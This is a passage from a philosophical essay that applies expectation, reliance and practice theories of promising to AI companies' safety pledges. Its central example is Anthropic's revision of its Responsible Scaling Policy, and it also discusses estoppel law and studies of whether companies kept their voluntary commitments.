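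A subtler defence relies on the words "unless B consents" in the first condition, since Jacob never suggested that his father's consent mattered. Perhaps the principle applies only when A leads B to expect that A will perform *even if A's reasons change*, unless B agrees to release A. Lewinsohn answers with a second case. Jonah, an observant Jew of eighteen, tells his father not to worry that he will go to a secular college, because he prefers a religious one and a respected rabbi has announced that Jewish law forbids enrolling in a secular college without parental consent. His father now expects him not to enrol in one, even if his preferences change, unless his father consents. If Jonah's preferences do change, and he enrols after both of them learn that the rabbi was mistaken, he breaks no promise, just as Jacob broke none.

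Lewinsohn concludes that the only way to exclude such cases is to include the promise in the first condition. But the principle would then amount to little more than a requirement that people keep their promises, and it would no longer explain why they must.

An AI company could reassure people in Jacob's way. Suppose its chief executive tells a worried official that pausing is in the company's interest, because an accident would ruin its reputation and drive away its best researchers. He is sincere and the official believes him. A year later, a rival is about to take over the market, and pausing looks like the greater threat to the business. Under Principle F, the company would have to pause or get the official's consent. If Lewinsohn is right, the company doesn't owe the official a pause, because it only told him about its interests and these have changed. The official may feel let down,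 but he could see from the start that the assurance depended on those interests.

It matters, then, that Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" and not that pausing was in its interest. In 2026 it argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe, which concerns its reasons for pausing. That argument would fully answer the charge that it broke a promise if it had offered only reasons in 2023. But it made a commitment, which is worth more than a list of reasons because it is supposed to hold even when the reasons look different.

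Not everyone would accept the verdict on Jacob. Van Roojen considers a man who says he is going to the hardware store, then realises on the way that he needs the car-parts shop instead. Normally he is free to change course, because nobody wanted assurance about where he was going. But if he spoke to give someone assurance they wanted, van Roojen thinks he may have an obligation to go to the hardware store, even though he made no promise. Van Roojen finds this "not all that crazy".

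This is more plausible for companies than for Jacob. His example is appealing partly because a young man should decide for himself whether to go to war, and Lewinsohn suggests that people have an interest in being able to reassure each other sincerely without taking on obligations. A company has a weaker claim to that freedom when its decision endangers strangers. But that danger counts against the decision whatever the company has said, so it doesn't show that the reassurance created an obligation.

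### The circularity objection

The expectation account also faces a puzzle about how anyone comes to believe a promise. Ben expects Ana to drive him to the airport because she has promised to, and he thinks she takes her obligations seriously. But under Principle F she has an obligation only if the first condition holds, and that condition holds only if Ben already expects her to come. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) argue that he therefore needs some other ground for expecting her before the principle can give him one. They find it in the social practice of promising, and the result is a hybrid theory.

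Van Roojen thinks Scanlon's account doesn't need the practice of promising, because people often form reasonable beliefs in this apparently circular way. He once drove a rental truck from New Jersey to Nebraska while his companion Jenny followed in a car. They lost each other on the road, at a time when few people had mobile phones. Both decided to call his parents, whose house they had left earlier that day. Calling made sense for each of them only if the other would call too, and each could work out that the other would see this. The economist Thomas Schelling found something similar when he asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they couldn't contact. Most chose Grand Central Station.

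In cases like these a weak initial reason is enough, because each person's confidence supports the other's. Van Roojen argues that a promise can start in the same way. Ana decides to come and says so. Since people generally tell the truth about their intentions, Ben has some reason to expect her. This modest expectation triggers Principle F, which gives Ana a further reason to come, which gives Ben a further reason to expect her, and so on. They don't have to work through each step, because both can see where the steps lead. The process also doesn't need an earlier duty to keep promises, since a norm of honesty requires Ana to say what she really intends but not to carry it out.

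This answers the charge of circularity, but it works only if Ben thinks that Ana will act on her obligations. Otherwise, learning that she has one gives him no more reason to expect her. An outsider may well believe that a company's leaders intend to pause and still doubt that a moral duty would influence them much once a competitor was ahead. His confidence would then need another source, such as the embarrassment of a public reversal, on which Karnofsky's hopes for RSPs partly rested. Principle F could still apply to an expectation of that kind. But Van Roojen would not say that a promise had produced it, because on his account a promise gives assurance through the obligation itself.

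### Companies that nobody believes

Complete doubt causes more trouble for the account than partial doubt. Scanlon discusses a case he calls the profligate pal, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Since the friend creates no expectation, on this account he seems to have no duty to keep his word, which is very hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a standing problem for expectation theories.

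By the same reasoning, an AI company would benefit from a bad record. Each time it broke a pledge, fewer people would believe the next one, so there would be fewer people it could owe anything to. Once everyone distrusted it, it could publish any commitment without being obligated to keep it.

Sceptics' reactions to Anthropic's revision illustrate both sides of this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest confidence in the RSP. He had none, so on the expectation account he is right not to feel betrayed. Habryka had also told people to assume that Anthropic would change its higher security requirements before it had to meet them, yet he calls the revision a meaningful breaking of a promise. If he never expected the company to keep the commitment, under Principle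 F he has no complaint of his own and can only complain on behalf of people who did.

A defender of the expectation account could perhaps reply that a public pledge reaches many people at once, and the company owes performance to those who believed it, even if others were sceptical. This is a fair reply in the case of the first RSP, which many people believed, but it doesn't help with a company whose pledges nobody believes any more.

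Van Roojen argues that Principle F should also cover expectations well short of certainty, because making someone think an act is merely probable and then not doing it is wrong for much the same reasons. Few sceptics were as sure as Yudkowsky. Suppose one of them thought in 2023 that Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of pausing when its policy required it, but would have said one in twenty had there been no policy. The policy gave her some assurance, so on this view Anthropic owed her something. But van Roojen allows that the duty may be stronger when there are stronger reasons to expect performance, in which case a company with a poor record would still owe less than one with a good record.

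Perhaps the promisee contributes an intention rather than a belief. Roth (2016) argues in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that to accept a promise is partly to intend that the promisor do the thing, and to let him know this. An eavesdropper who is certain that the promisor will perform still hasn't accepted the promise and can't release him from it. Roth's defence of Scanlon leaves little room for a sceptic to accept a company's pledge in order to hold the company to it, because it adds the view that a person who intends something believes it will happen. Someone who is sure that the company won't pause can't sincerely intend that it will. Theories on which a promise is an invitation to trust have a similar difficulty, since a sceptic declines the invitation.

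A defender of the account could also accept the result and say that the distrusted company does wrong in other ways. It wronged the people who believed its earlier pledges, and it may be trying to deceive people with the new one. Its duty not to release a model that endangers the public doesn't depend on any pledge. These points are true, but they don't explain why the company should do the particular thing it pledged. If Ana oversleeps again, she can hardly defend herself by telling Ben that he never believed her anyway. Lewinsohn likewise finds it counterintuitive that promisors escape their obligations because they failed to raise expectations.

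A company can also lower expectations by being honest. When the 2026 revision came out, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. GovAI also thought it better, on balance, for companies to be honest about their constraints than to retain commitments they won't follow. Readers who believed Karnofsky expected little from the new policy. Under Principle F the company therefore owes them little, which is fair because he warned them before they could count on more. But a company whose broken promises have taught people to expect nothing owes just as little for its next pledge, and the six conditions don't distinguish it from the honest company.

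## The reliance account: duties to people who acted on a pledge

People who believe a company's safety pledge sometimes act on it. They may take a job there, invest, or stop campaigning for a law that would have required what the company pledged. If the company then drops the pledge, they seem to have a stronger complaint than someone who was only reassured by it. The American legal scholars Lon Fuller and William Perdue wrote in 1936 that a promisee who has relied on a promise "certainly presents a more pressing case for relief" than one who is merely disappointed (quoted in Metzger and Phillips 1990, *Promissory Estoppel and Reliance on Illusory Promises*). The reliance account holds that promises bind because people depend on them in this way.

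### Promises as invitations to rely

The idea goes back at least to the French jurist François de Connan, who argued that a promise creates an obligation only if someone has relied on it or given a promise in return. The English contract lawyer Patrick Atiyah developed a similar view in *Promises, Morals, and Law* (1981). He wrote that one of the chief grounds for keeping promises is that they "positively invite reliance", and he doubted that a promise has much force before anyone has acted on it or paid for it.

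The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick (1972) put more weight on what the promisor does. He thought the duty to keep promises is part of a wider duty not to let people down after knowingly inducing them to rely on you. A promisor intends the other person to rely on him and to recognize that intention. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) describes a promise as an invitation to rely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that relying in her sense is more than believing, because it includes planning around what the promisor will do.

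The invitation matters because people rely on many things without being invited to. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his afternoon walk, but he would not have wronged them by staying indoors.

Scanlon's view protects people who wanted only assurance, but a theory based on reliance has trouble explaining what the man with the guilty secret loses when it gets out. For the same reason, someone who took comfort from Anthropic's pause commitment but didn't act on it has little or no complaint under the reliance account. The account also doesn't help with companies that nobody believes, since people don't usually plan around a pledge they expect a company to break.

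The reliance account also faces a version of the circularity objection. Metzger and Phillips cite critics who argue that people rely on promises because the law enforces them, so their reliance can't be the reason for enforcing them. This objection is less convincing as a point about morality, since people often rely on what others tell them simply because they think it is true, and they can lose a great deal if it isn't.

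### Manipulation, due care and loss prevention

Scanlon proposes three principles to protect people who rely on others, and they apply whether or not anyone has made a promise. In one of his examples, two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon. One gets the other to throw back his boomerang by letting him think he will get his spear in return, then walks off without returning it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out that Scanlon thinks this is wrong even though the two have made no promise and share no convention.

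Principle M forbids this kind of manipulation. Lee gives the full text in *Scanlon's Principle M*. In plainer words, A may not get B to do something by leading B to expect a particular return for it if A does not intend to provide that return and can foresee that B will suffer a significant loss. Like Principle F, it allows special justifications.

Principle D requires a speaker to take due care not to create false expectations when he has good reason to think that others would lose significantly by relying on what he said. Even a sincere speaker can create such expectations by speaking too loosely.

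Principle L applies once the expectation exists. If someone has led another person to expect something, on purpose or through negligence, and has good reason to think she will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, he must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. He can do what she expects, warn her in time, or compensate her.

These principles can create duties that a company never wrote down, because they depend on what it led people to expect, not on whether it used the word "commit". But these duties are mostly weaker than the duty to keep a promise because, as Pomona College notes, a company can satisfy them by giving a warning or compensation.

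### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, Nadia, an engineer, has two job offers. An AI company that has pledged to pause if its safeguards fall behind offers her $300,000 a year, and a rival with no such pledge offers $420,000. She asks the first company's recruiter about the pledge and takes the job because of his answer, giving up $10,000 a month. In month 6, the company begins planning to drop the pledge. It announces this in month 18. The rival would have hired her on the same terms at any time.

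| | Month 0: Nadia accepts | Month 6: planning begins | Month 18: announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (manipulation) | Don't recruit her with a pledge the company has no intention of keeping | The same rule for new recruits | The same rule for whatever replaces the pledge |
| D (due care) | Tell her that the pledge could change | Stop giving new recruits the old assurance | Make clear how firm the replacement is |
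| L (loss prevention) | Nothing yet | Warn her, or be ready to cover her losses | Compensate her if it gave no warning |
| F (promises) | Pause if the condition is met, unless she agrees otherwise | The same, unless she releases the company | The same, despite the announcement |

Principle M fits Nadia's case less neatly than the table suggests. It covers offers of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the company never offered to pause in return for her joining. One could make the principle fit by saying that the recruiter offered her a job at a company that would pause. Either way, if the company was sincere in month 0, it did not manipulate her.

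By month 18 she has given up $180,000. A warning in month 6 would have let her leave and avoid $120,000 of that loss, so Principle L gives her a strong claim to that amount if the company kept quiet.

The first $60,000 is harder to judge. Nadia gave it up to work for a company that would stop when its models became dangerous. One could say she got this, because the company still meant to keep its pledge during those six months, but the time to stop was still in the future. If the recruiter told her that the pledge might change, she took a known risk and the company probably owes her nothing for this period. If he told her it was permanent, his carelessness is a good reason for the company to repay her.

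Under Principle F, the company has not yet broken its promise to Nadia in month 18. If its safeguards fall behind in month 24 and it carries on, it breaks the promise then, even if it warned her in month 6 and has paid her the full $180,000. She may agree to release the company in exchange for money, but the company can't make that decision for her.

*The value of a promise* (1992) criticises Scanlon for drawing on both expectation and reliance, on the grounds that the two are incommensurable. The example gives this objection some support, as no sum of money is obviously worth the same to Nadia as a pause. But Scanlon may not need a common measure, because the company can owe her compensation under one principle and a pause under another. Similarly, a driver who damages his neighbour's car still has to return a ladder he borrowed from her.

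### Warning people before a decision

The twelve months between planning and announcement in Nadia's case match the real gap. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version of the RSP in February 2025, and the company announced it in February 2026. In between, the company published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the old policy, both of which kept the central pledge.

Anthropic arguably had nothing to warn anyone about for most of that year. Karnofsky wanted the change, but he was one adviser, and his proposal did not establish what the company intended. The board reportedly approved the new version only shortly before its release. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, asked when Anthropic had decided that the earlier commitments were not firm. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who had called the company's earlier statements poor judgement, replied that the process had been less formal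 than the question implied. He described a shared sense of what would be reasonable, and drafts that took a very long time to finish.

Early warnings also have drawbacks. If a company says it might drop a requirement, its staff may stop working towards it while it is still in force. People may change their plans because of a proposal that is never adopted. And employees will be slower to suggest changes if each one has to be announced publicly.

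But Principle L depends on what a company has good reason to believe, and it can have good reason to expect a loss before it has decided anything. Suppose that in month 6 Nadia's employer thought there was a one-in-three chance that it would drop the pledge. If it says nothing, she has a one-in-three chance of wasting $120,000 over the next year, an expected loss of $40,000. Telling her that the pledge was under review would be a fairly small burden on the company. It would also be true, and she could decide for herself whether to wait.

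Anthropic's duty to speak up was probably weak in February 2025 and much stronger by the end of the year. Thomas says that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and that even more could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. An existing employee in Nadia's position therefore had a fair chance to find out, but a candidate choosing between two offers in December 2025 had no such chance unless someone at the company told her.

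Active reassurance is harder to excuse than silence. Principle D applies to each new assurance, so once the proposal was under serious discussion, anyone who knew about it and used the pause commitment to persuade a recruit or answer a critic should have mentioned the proposal. Version 2.2, published in May 2025, is a borderline case. It accurately described the policy then in force, but readers would naturally have taken a new version as a sign that Anthropic meant to keep the commitment, which Karnofsky was already arguing against.

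How much notice is enough also depends on what people were using the pledge for. Karnofsky considered waiting until the last possible moment but rejected the idea, partly because he thought it would send a worse signal to other companies. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher capability thresholds within two years. People who were counting on Anthropic to stop at those thresholds therefore had some time to make other plans, but the notice came too late for anyone who had already given up a salary by turning down a job because of the pledge.

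### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

The reliance account is most useful when there is no written pledge. From about 2022, many people concerned with AI safety believed Anthropic had said it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which they understood to mean that it would not release models more capable than those its competitors had already released. Anthropic seems never to have published such a commitment.

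The pseudonymous writer Gwern says he discussed Anthropic's plans at some length with Dario Amodei in late October 2022. He came away thinking that the company would build frontier models for safety research but release only the second-best, and would wait for someone else to move first. He decided to say so publicly after learning that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had formed a similar impression from Amodei. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him in 2022, as a reason to worry less, that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier.

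The closest thing to a public statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. But Anthropic also called its strategy a balancing act, since too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The document describes a wish and a past decision, and doesn't rule out releasing the best model on the market later.

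Others remember the strategy differently. Evan Hubinger says that when he was considering joining Anthropic, he got the impression that it would think carefully about each release, but not that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. Some employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority at the time, not a commitment. By one account, Anthropic said in 2024 that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

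Anthropic had released Claude 3 that March. It said the model set new industry benchmarks, and argued that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI in a good direction. Critics took this as a reversal. Others replied that Claude 3 had hardly moved the frontier, since Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement that a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had higher reported scores. That defence no longer held after later releases.

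The mismatch has several possible explanations. Amodei may have meant what his listeners heard and later changed his mind. He may have spoken loosely, or they may have heard more than he said. Some critics suspect that he chose words that would reassure people without committing him to anything. To apply Principle F, we would need to know which explanation is right, because it covers only someone who sets out to give assurance. Principle L also covers negligence, so it can apply in most of these cases. If Anthropic was responsible for the belief, knew that people were acting on it and planned to do something else, it should have told them.

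Hubinger thinks the RSP did this, because from September 2023 Anthropic said openly that its safety procedures limited how fast it would scale. A LessWrong commenter who had believed in the earlier policy replied that the RSP could equally describe a company scaling while it stayed behind the frontier. This is a good reply, because a warning has to be recognisable to the people who need it. One sentence saying that Anthropic no longer planned to hold back its best models would have been enough.

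It is much less clear how many people were owed that sentence. The evidence comes mainly from private conversations. Habryka is convinced that Anthropic's employees made strong assurances about the RSP, but even he accepts that the evidence about the frontier looks ambiguous from outside. Gwern noted that Claude 1 and Claude 2 were in line with what he had understood. But a pattern of cautious releases would not by itself create a duty, any more than Kant's regular walks did.

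The losses are hard to assess too. One person who had apparently shared research ideas with Anthropic wrote after the release of Claude 3 that they would probably stop for a while, which is a fairly small adjustment. An investor whose shares have risen has lost no money, but he may have helped pay for a race he wanted to slow down. That should probably count as a loss, just as a donor loses something if a hospital spends his gift on a casino. Cash couldn't make up for this loss, which makes a timely warning more important.

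Even so, Principle L would not have required Anthropic to stay behind its competitors indefinitely. Anthropic could have released whatever it otherwise had the right to release, once it had given fair notice and compensated for any losses that the notice came too late to prevent.

### Promissory estoppel

American law has a similar doctrine with similar limits. In a case included in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a man wrote to his brother's widow in 1840 that if she came to see him, he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved about sixty miles. After two years he put her in an uncomfortable house in the woods, and later made her leave that too. An Alabama court held that she had no claim because his promise was a mere gift. One of the judges thought the trouble she had gone to should have made the promise binding.

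The legal doctrine of *promissory estoppel* developed to help people who rely on a promise. Under Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or hold back, it does so, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. In judging injustice, courts can consider whether the reliance was reasonable, how definite and substantial it was, and how formal the promise was. If the promise is binding, they may still limit the remedy "as justice requires".

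One of the Restatement's illustrations closely resembles a revisable pledge. A radio distributor wrongly tells a man that the manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and that he can start hiring salesmen. Such dealerships are revocable at will. The man spends $1,150 on preparations but never receives the dealership. He can recover the $1,150, but not the profit he would have made on his first thirty radios. In another version, the distributor misleads him deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and makes him buy a dead dealer's assets, and he can recover the lost profit as well.

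If a court treated Nadia the same way, she might recover some or all of her $180,000, but the court would probably not order the company to pause. The usual remedy would therefore be closer to Principle L than to Principle F.

A disclaimer could defeat her claim entirely. In law, an *illusory promise* is worded as a promise but leaves the speaker under no obligation. "We will pause, but we may change this policy whenever we like" comes close to that. According to Metzger and Phillips, lawyers long assumed that promissory estoppel could not enforce such statements, and the Restatement does not endorse using it that way. But the two found that many courts had used other means, such as the duty of good faith, to protect people who relied on illusory promises. They argue that courts should sometimes do this openly through estoppel.

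Whether Nadia's reliance was reasonable would depend largely on what the recruiter told her about the disclaimer. If he showed it to her, she could hardly claim that it was reasonable to count on the pledge lasting. If he told her to ignore it because the company had bound itself to the pledge, her reliance looks more reasonable, since he was representing the company. She would still have to persuade a court that his words were definite enough to be a promise.

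Conduct can sometimes make up for vague words. Open Casebook includes a 2008 case from Maine in which a couple had often talked about leaving land to their children. Their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000, with her father's agreement and a good deal of his labour. The parents then refused to transfer the land. The trial court found their statements too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court set the judgment aside and sent the case back, noting that the trial court's findings had not considered the parents' actions together with their statements. Remarks about staying behind the frontier would be at least as indefinite as the family's talk about land. Someone who relied on those remarks would have a stronger claim if she could show that Anthropic knew how she planned to act on them and helped her do it.

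## The practice account: pledges as moves in a shared institution

If nobody believes a company's pledges or plans around them, the company owes very little under the expectation and reliance accounts. The practice account better explains why it should still keep its word, because anyone who uses the institution of promising must follow its rules, whatever effect the promise has on the listener.

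### Hume's convention

The philosopher David Hume found it mysterious that people could create a duty by willing it. In a passage from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compared this to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. He concluded that promises are a human invention. He thought people who had never lived in society could not make promises to each other, even if they could read each other's minds.

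Hume's story of how people invented promising starts with a problem of trust. Suppose two farmers' corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but the one who helps first can't be sure the other will return the favour. So neither helps, and both lose part of their crop. People learn from experience that they would all do better with a form of words that puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Each person then keeps his word because he expects others to keep theirs, and self-interest is enough to get the practice going. Moral feeling comes later, when people see how useful the practice is and start to disapprove of anyone who breaks its rules.

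Safety pledges have at least reached the stage where reputation is at stake. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks a company that walks back its promises harms its reputation, even if it had a strong reason. But that harm doesn't show that the company had a duty to keep its promises. Encarnacion (2016), in *Contract, From Promise to Commodity*, points out that breaking a social rule is not automatically wrong. A tennis player who walks off halfway through a match forfeits it, but ordinarily she does nothing immoral. A practice theory therefore has to add a moral reason for following the rules.

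One reason to keep a promise, which Encarnacion associates with Hume, is a general duty not to undermine valuable practices. But a single broken promise rarely undermines the practice of promising. In *The Normative Force of Promising*, Woods imagines someone who promises a dying friend to water an ugly plant and then lets it wither. Nobody else knew about the promise, so breaking it didn't harm the practice, yet he should have watered the plant.

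### Rawls's argument from fairness

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a different reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He begins with the central rule of promising: someone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excuses apply. By itself this is only a social rule, like the offside rule in football. Rawls then adds a moral principle, the principle of fairness, which requires people to follow an institution's rules if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. A practice that held people to promises made under threat would presumably be unjust, but ordinary promising is just. Someone who makes a promise chooses to use the practice, usually to gain another person's trust, so fairness requires her to follow its rule and keep her promise.

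Someone who makes a promise and breaks it is a free-rider. A passenger without a ticket won't bankrupt the railway, but he travels at the expense of the people who paid. Promises are worth something only because most people keep theirs, often at some sacrifice. Someone who benefits from the trust this creates but won't make the same sacrifice treats those people unfairly, even if the practice survives.

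The pause commitment seems to fit this description. Anthropic chose to write "we commit", which impressed readers because people who use that phrase generally expect others to hold them to it. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Habryka says the assurances hugely benefited Anthropic's employees by giving them social licence to work there. If the company and its staff accepted that benefit, fairness required them to follow the rule.

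This argument covers distrusted companies better than the expectation account does, though not perfectly. Even a company that nobody fully believes usually gets something for its pledge, such as a favourable headline or an invitation to a summit. If it gets nothing, it is less clear what benefit it has accepted.

### Who has a right to complain

Scanlon objected in 1990 that this kind of theory misidentifies who is wronged. If breaking a promise is wrong because it takes advantage of everyone who upholds the practice, then they all have the same complaint. As van Roojen points out, they could all expect an apology and could all forgive the offender. But if Ana promises Ben a lift to the airport and doesn't give him one, she owes the apology to Ben, and only he can forgive her.

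Kolodny and Wallace's hybrid theory answers the objection by using fairness and expectation to explain different duties. Because a practice of promising exists, Ana has a duty of fairness to come. That duty gives Ben a separate ground for expecting her, which is needed to meet the circularity objection. Once he expects her, Principle F applies, and she owes the lift to Ben in particular. If Ana stays in bed, she wrongs Ben by letting him down, and she is also unfair to people in general.

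Van Roojen thinks the hybrid has trouble explaining how promising began. Nobody can free-ride on a practice that doesn't exist yet, so the first people who made promises had no duty of fairness to keep them. They must have mistakenly thought they were bound, and this mistake created the practice that binds everyone now. This is an odd history, though he doesn't find it incoherent.

Woods also explains Ben's special position by arguing that the rules of a practice can themselves settle who may complain. For most promises this is the promisee, but people make wedding vows in front of witnesses, and a much larger group may complain if a vow is broken.

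A public safety pledge looks more like the vow. Scanlon's objection relies on the conviction that the complaint belongs to one person, and the pause commitment has no obvious counterpart to Ben. The practice account does not reserve the complaint for one person, which counts against it in the case of Ana's lift but may count in its favour here. It can explain, for instance, why a sceptic such as Habryka has a grievance of his own, which Principle F cannot. Under Rawls's argument he has the same grievance as anybody else who keeps commitments, and on the hybrid theory the people who believed Anthropic have a further one.

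### Which practice a safety pledge belongs to

All this assumes that Anthropic was using the ordinary practice of promising. It might instead have been taking part in a newer practice, in which companies publish safety frameworks that everyone expects them to update. A railway that issues a new timetable breaks no promise to passengers who preferred the old one. If safety frameworks are like timetables, the practice permits companies to revise them, and a company that does so isn't free-riding.

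Companies' descriptions of their frameworks give some support to this view. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it had always intended the RSP to be "a living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, and the company publishes the new version with a list of differences by the day it takes effect. Lawmakers also expect revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) reports that California requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of any material change, and that the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least once a year.

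But these laws came later and can't show what the practice was in September 2023. The RSP was then the only framework of its kind, so there was no custom of revising such frameworks. Van Roojen's point about beginnings applies here too. The first company to publish a framework could tell readers that the framework might change, but could not rely on a shared understanding of which changes were acceptable. Readers had to interpret "we commit to pause" using the practice they already knew.

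Audiences' reactions to the pledge are further evidence. GovAI observed that many people appear to have read the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them, although its own researchers had doubted that the company would pause. According to thezvi, almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic's removal of the commitment as abandoning or walking back core safety promises, terms that newspapers don't use for a new timetable.

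But thezvi also says that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its commitments purely because it had made them, even where pausing made no sense. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. These reactions could suggest that the critics never regarded the pledge as a full promise, but the evidence is weak because people react the same way to an ordinary promise that someone should never have made.

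Reactions to earlier revisions are more helpful. Zhu compared version 2.0 of the RSP with version 1.0 and found 79 material changes, 47 of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the policy. Yet thezvi, looking back, says only that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient", and applies the charge of broken promises only to version 3.0. GovAI likewise welcomed Anthropic's willingness to keep revising the RSP, but reported that Anthropic had lost some people's trust by dropping the pause commitment.

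These readers seem to have accepted changes to the details but not to the pledge that the details served. Encarnacion draws a similar distinction between the central and ancillary rules of promising. Societies can differ over whether a promisor must perform in person or may send a substitute, but a society whose members could drop their promises whenever they preferred to wouldn't have a practice of promising. The early RSP most plausibly belonged to a mixed practice of this kind. Anthropic was free to change its test intervals and the fine print of its security standards, but removing the pause commitment changed the pledge itself.

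Companies often weaken their frameworks, but that doesn't show that the practice allows it, just as frequent speeding doesn't show that speeding is allowed. In Zhu's comparison of twelve pairs of successive versions, from the seven companies that had published more than one, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Claude models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

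The newer practice also has its own rules, and the same figures suggest that companies often break them. If revision is a permitted move, companies must presumably make it openly. Zhu found that when companies published an account of their changes, it did not identify 30 per cent of the material changes at all. For another 34 per cent, it mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. Companies were also less likely to identify a weakening clearly than a strengthening. Google DeepMind, for example, once illustrated its threshold for models that accelerate AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the figure and the dates, and reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

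*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a weaker text doesn't always mean weaker safety work inside the company, but it concludes that without a change log or a rationale, outsiders can hardly tell whether a revision reflects learning or retreat.

By these rules, removing the pause commitment was one of Anthropic's better moves, because the company announced it and explained its reasons at length. Anthropic did less well with the rest of version 3.0. Zhu counted 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of them even in general terms. One of those 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

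### How companies acted on the White House commitments

Any duty of fairness also depends on whether others follow the practice. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

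The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, and most scored zero.

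These scores don't measure how often companies kept their promises. Companies got credit only for actions they had published evidence of, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish any. A careful company might also prefer not to describe its security in detail. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. Some commitments were so vague that almost any effort would satisfy them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether a company did something because of its pledge or would have done it anyway.

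The commitment companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check because publication is the promised act. The number of signatories later grew to twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published a framework by November 2025.

This is a weak basis for a practice with moral authority. A social rule exists only if people generally follow it, and in Hume's account each person performs because he is confident the others will. If half the passengers on a railway travelled without tickets, it would be harder to accuse any one of them of exploiting the rest.

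But the practice in this case extends beyond the AI industry. A company that says "we commit" draws on trust that people have built up by paying their debts and turning up when they said they would. That practice is in good order, regardless of how sixteen technology companies handled their pledges on watermarks. Uneven compliance therefore weakens the idea of a special duty among AI developers, but it leaves the ordinary duty to keep promises more or less intact.

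Conventions about promising vary between settings, which complicates the account. Woods thinks some of them don't count certain doubtful promises as promises at all. If AI companies break enough pledges, "we commit" might come to mean very little when they write it, and the industry would have escaped its duties by ignoring them. Rawls's first condition, that the practice be just, offers some protection against this, because an arrangement in which companies collected trust from the public and owed nothing in return would hardly be just. Companies would also continue to benefit from the phrase's old meaning until everyone understood that it had changed.

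### Duties among developers

Companies that sign a pledge together may also owe something to each other. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people can form a *joint commitment*, "a commitment of two or more persons by two or more persons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They form one when each openly expresses readiness to join the others in committing them all, and all of them know this. Each must then do what they can, along with the rest, to carry it out. A joint commitment is more than a set of individual decisions that happen to match. Because the parties made it together, it is natural to think that none of them can cancel it alone.

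The Seoul commitments partly fit this description. Sixteen companies endorsed one text at the same summit, and each knew that the others had done so. If they formed a joint commitment, a signatory that gave up its part would wrong the others. Google and Anthropic, for example, could each complain if the other did so. But in the text, each company undertakes to control the risks of its own models. Similarly, if twenty smokers each vow on the same stage to quit, one who smokes the next day hasn't necessarily let down the others.

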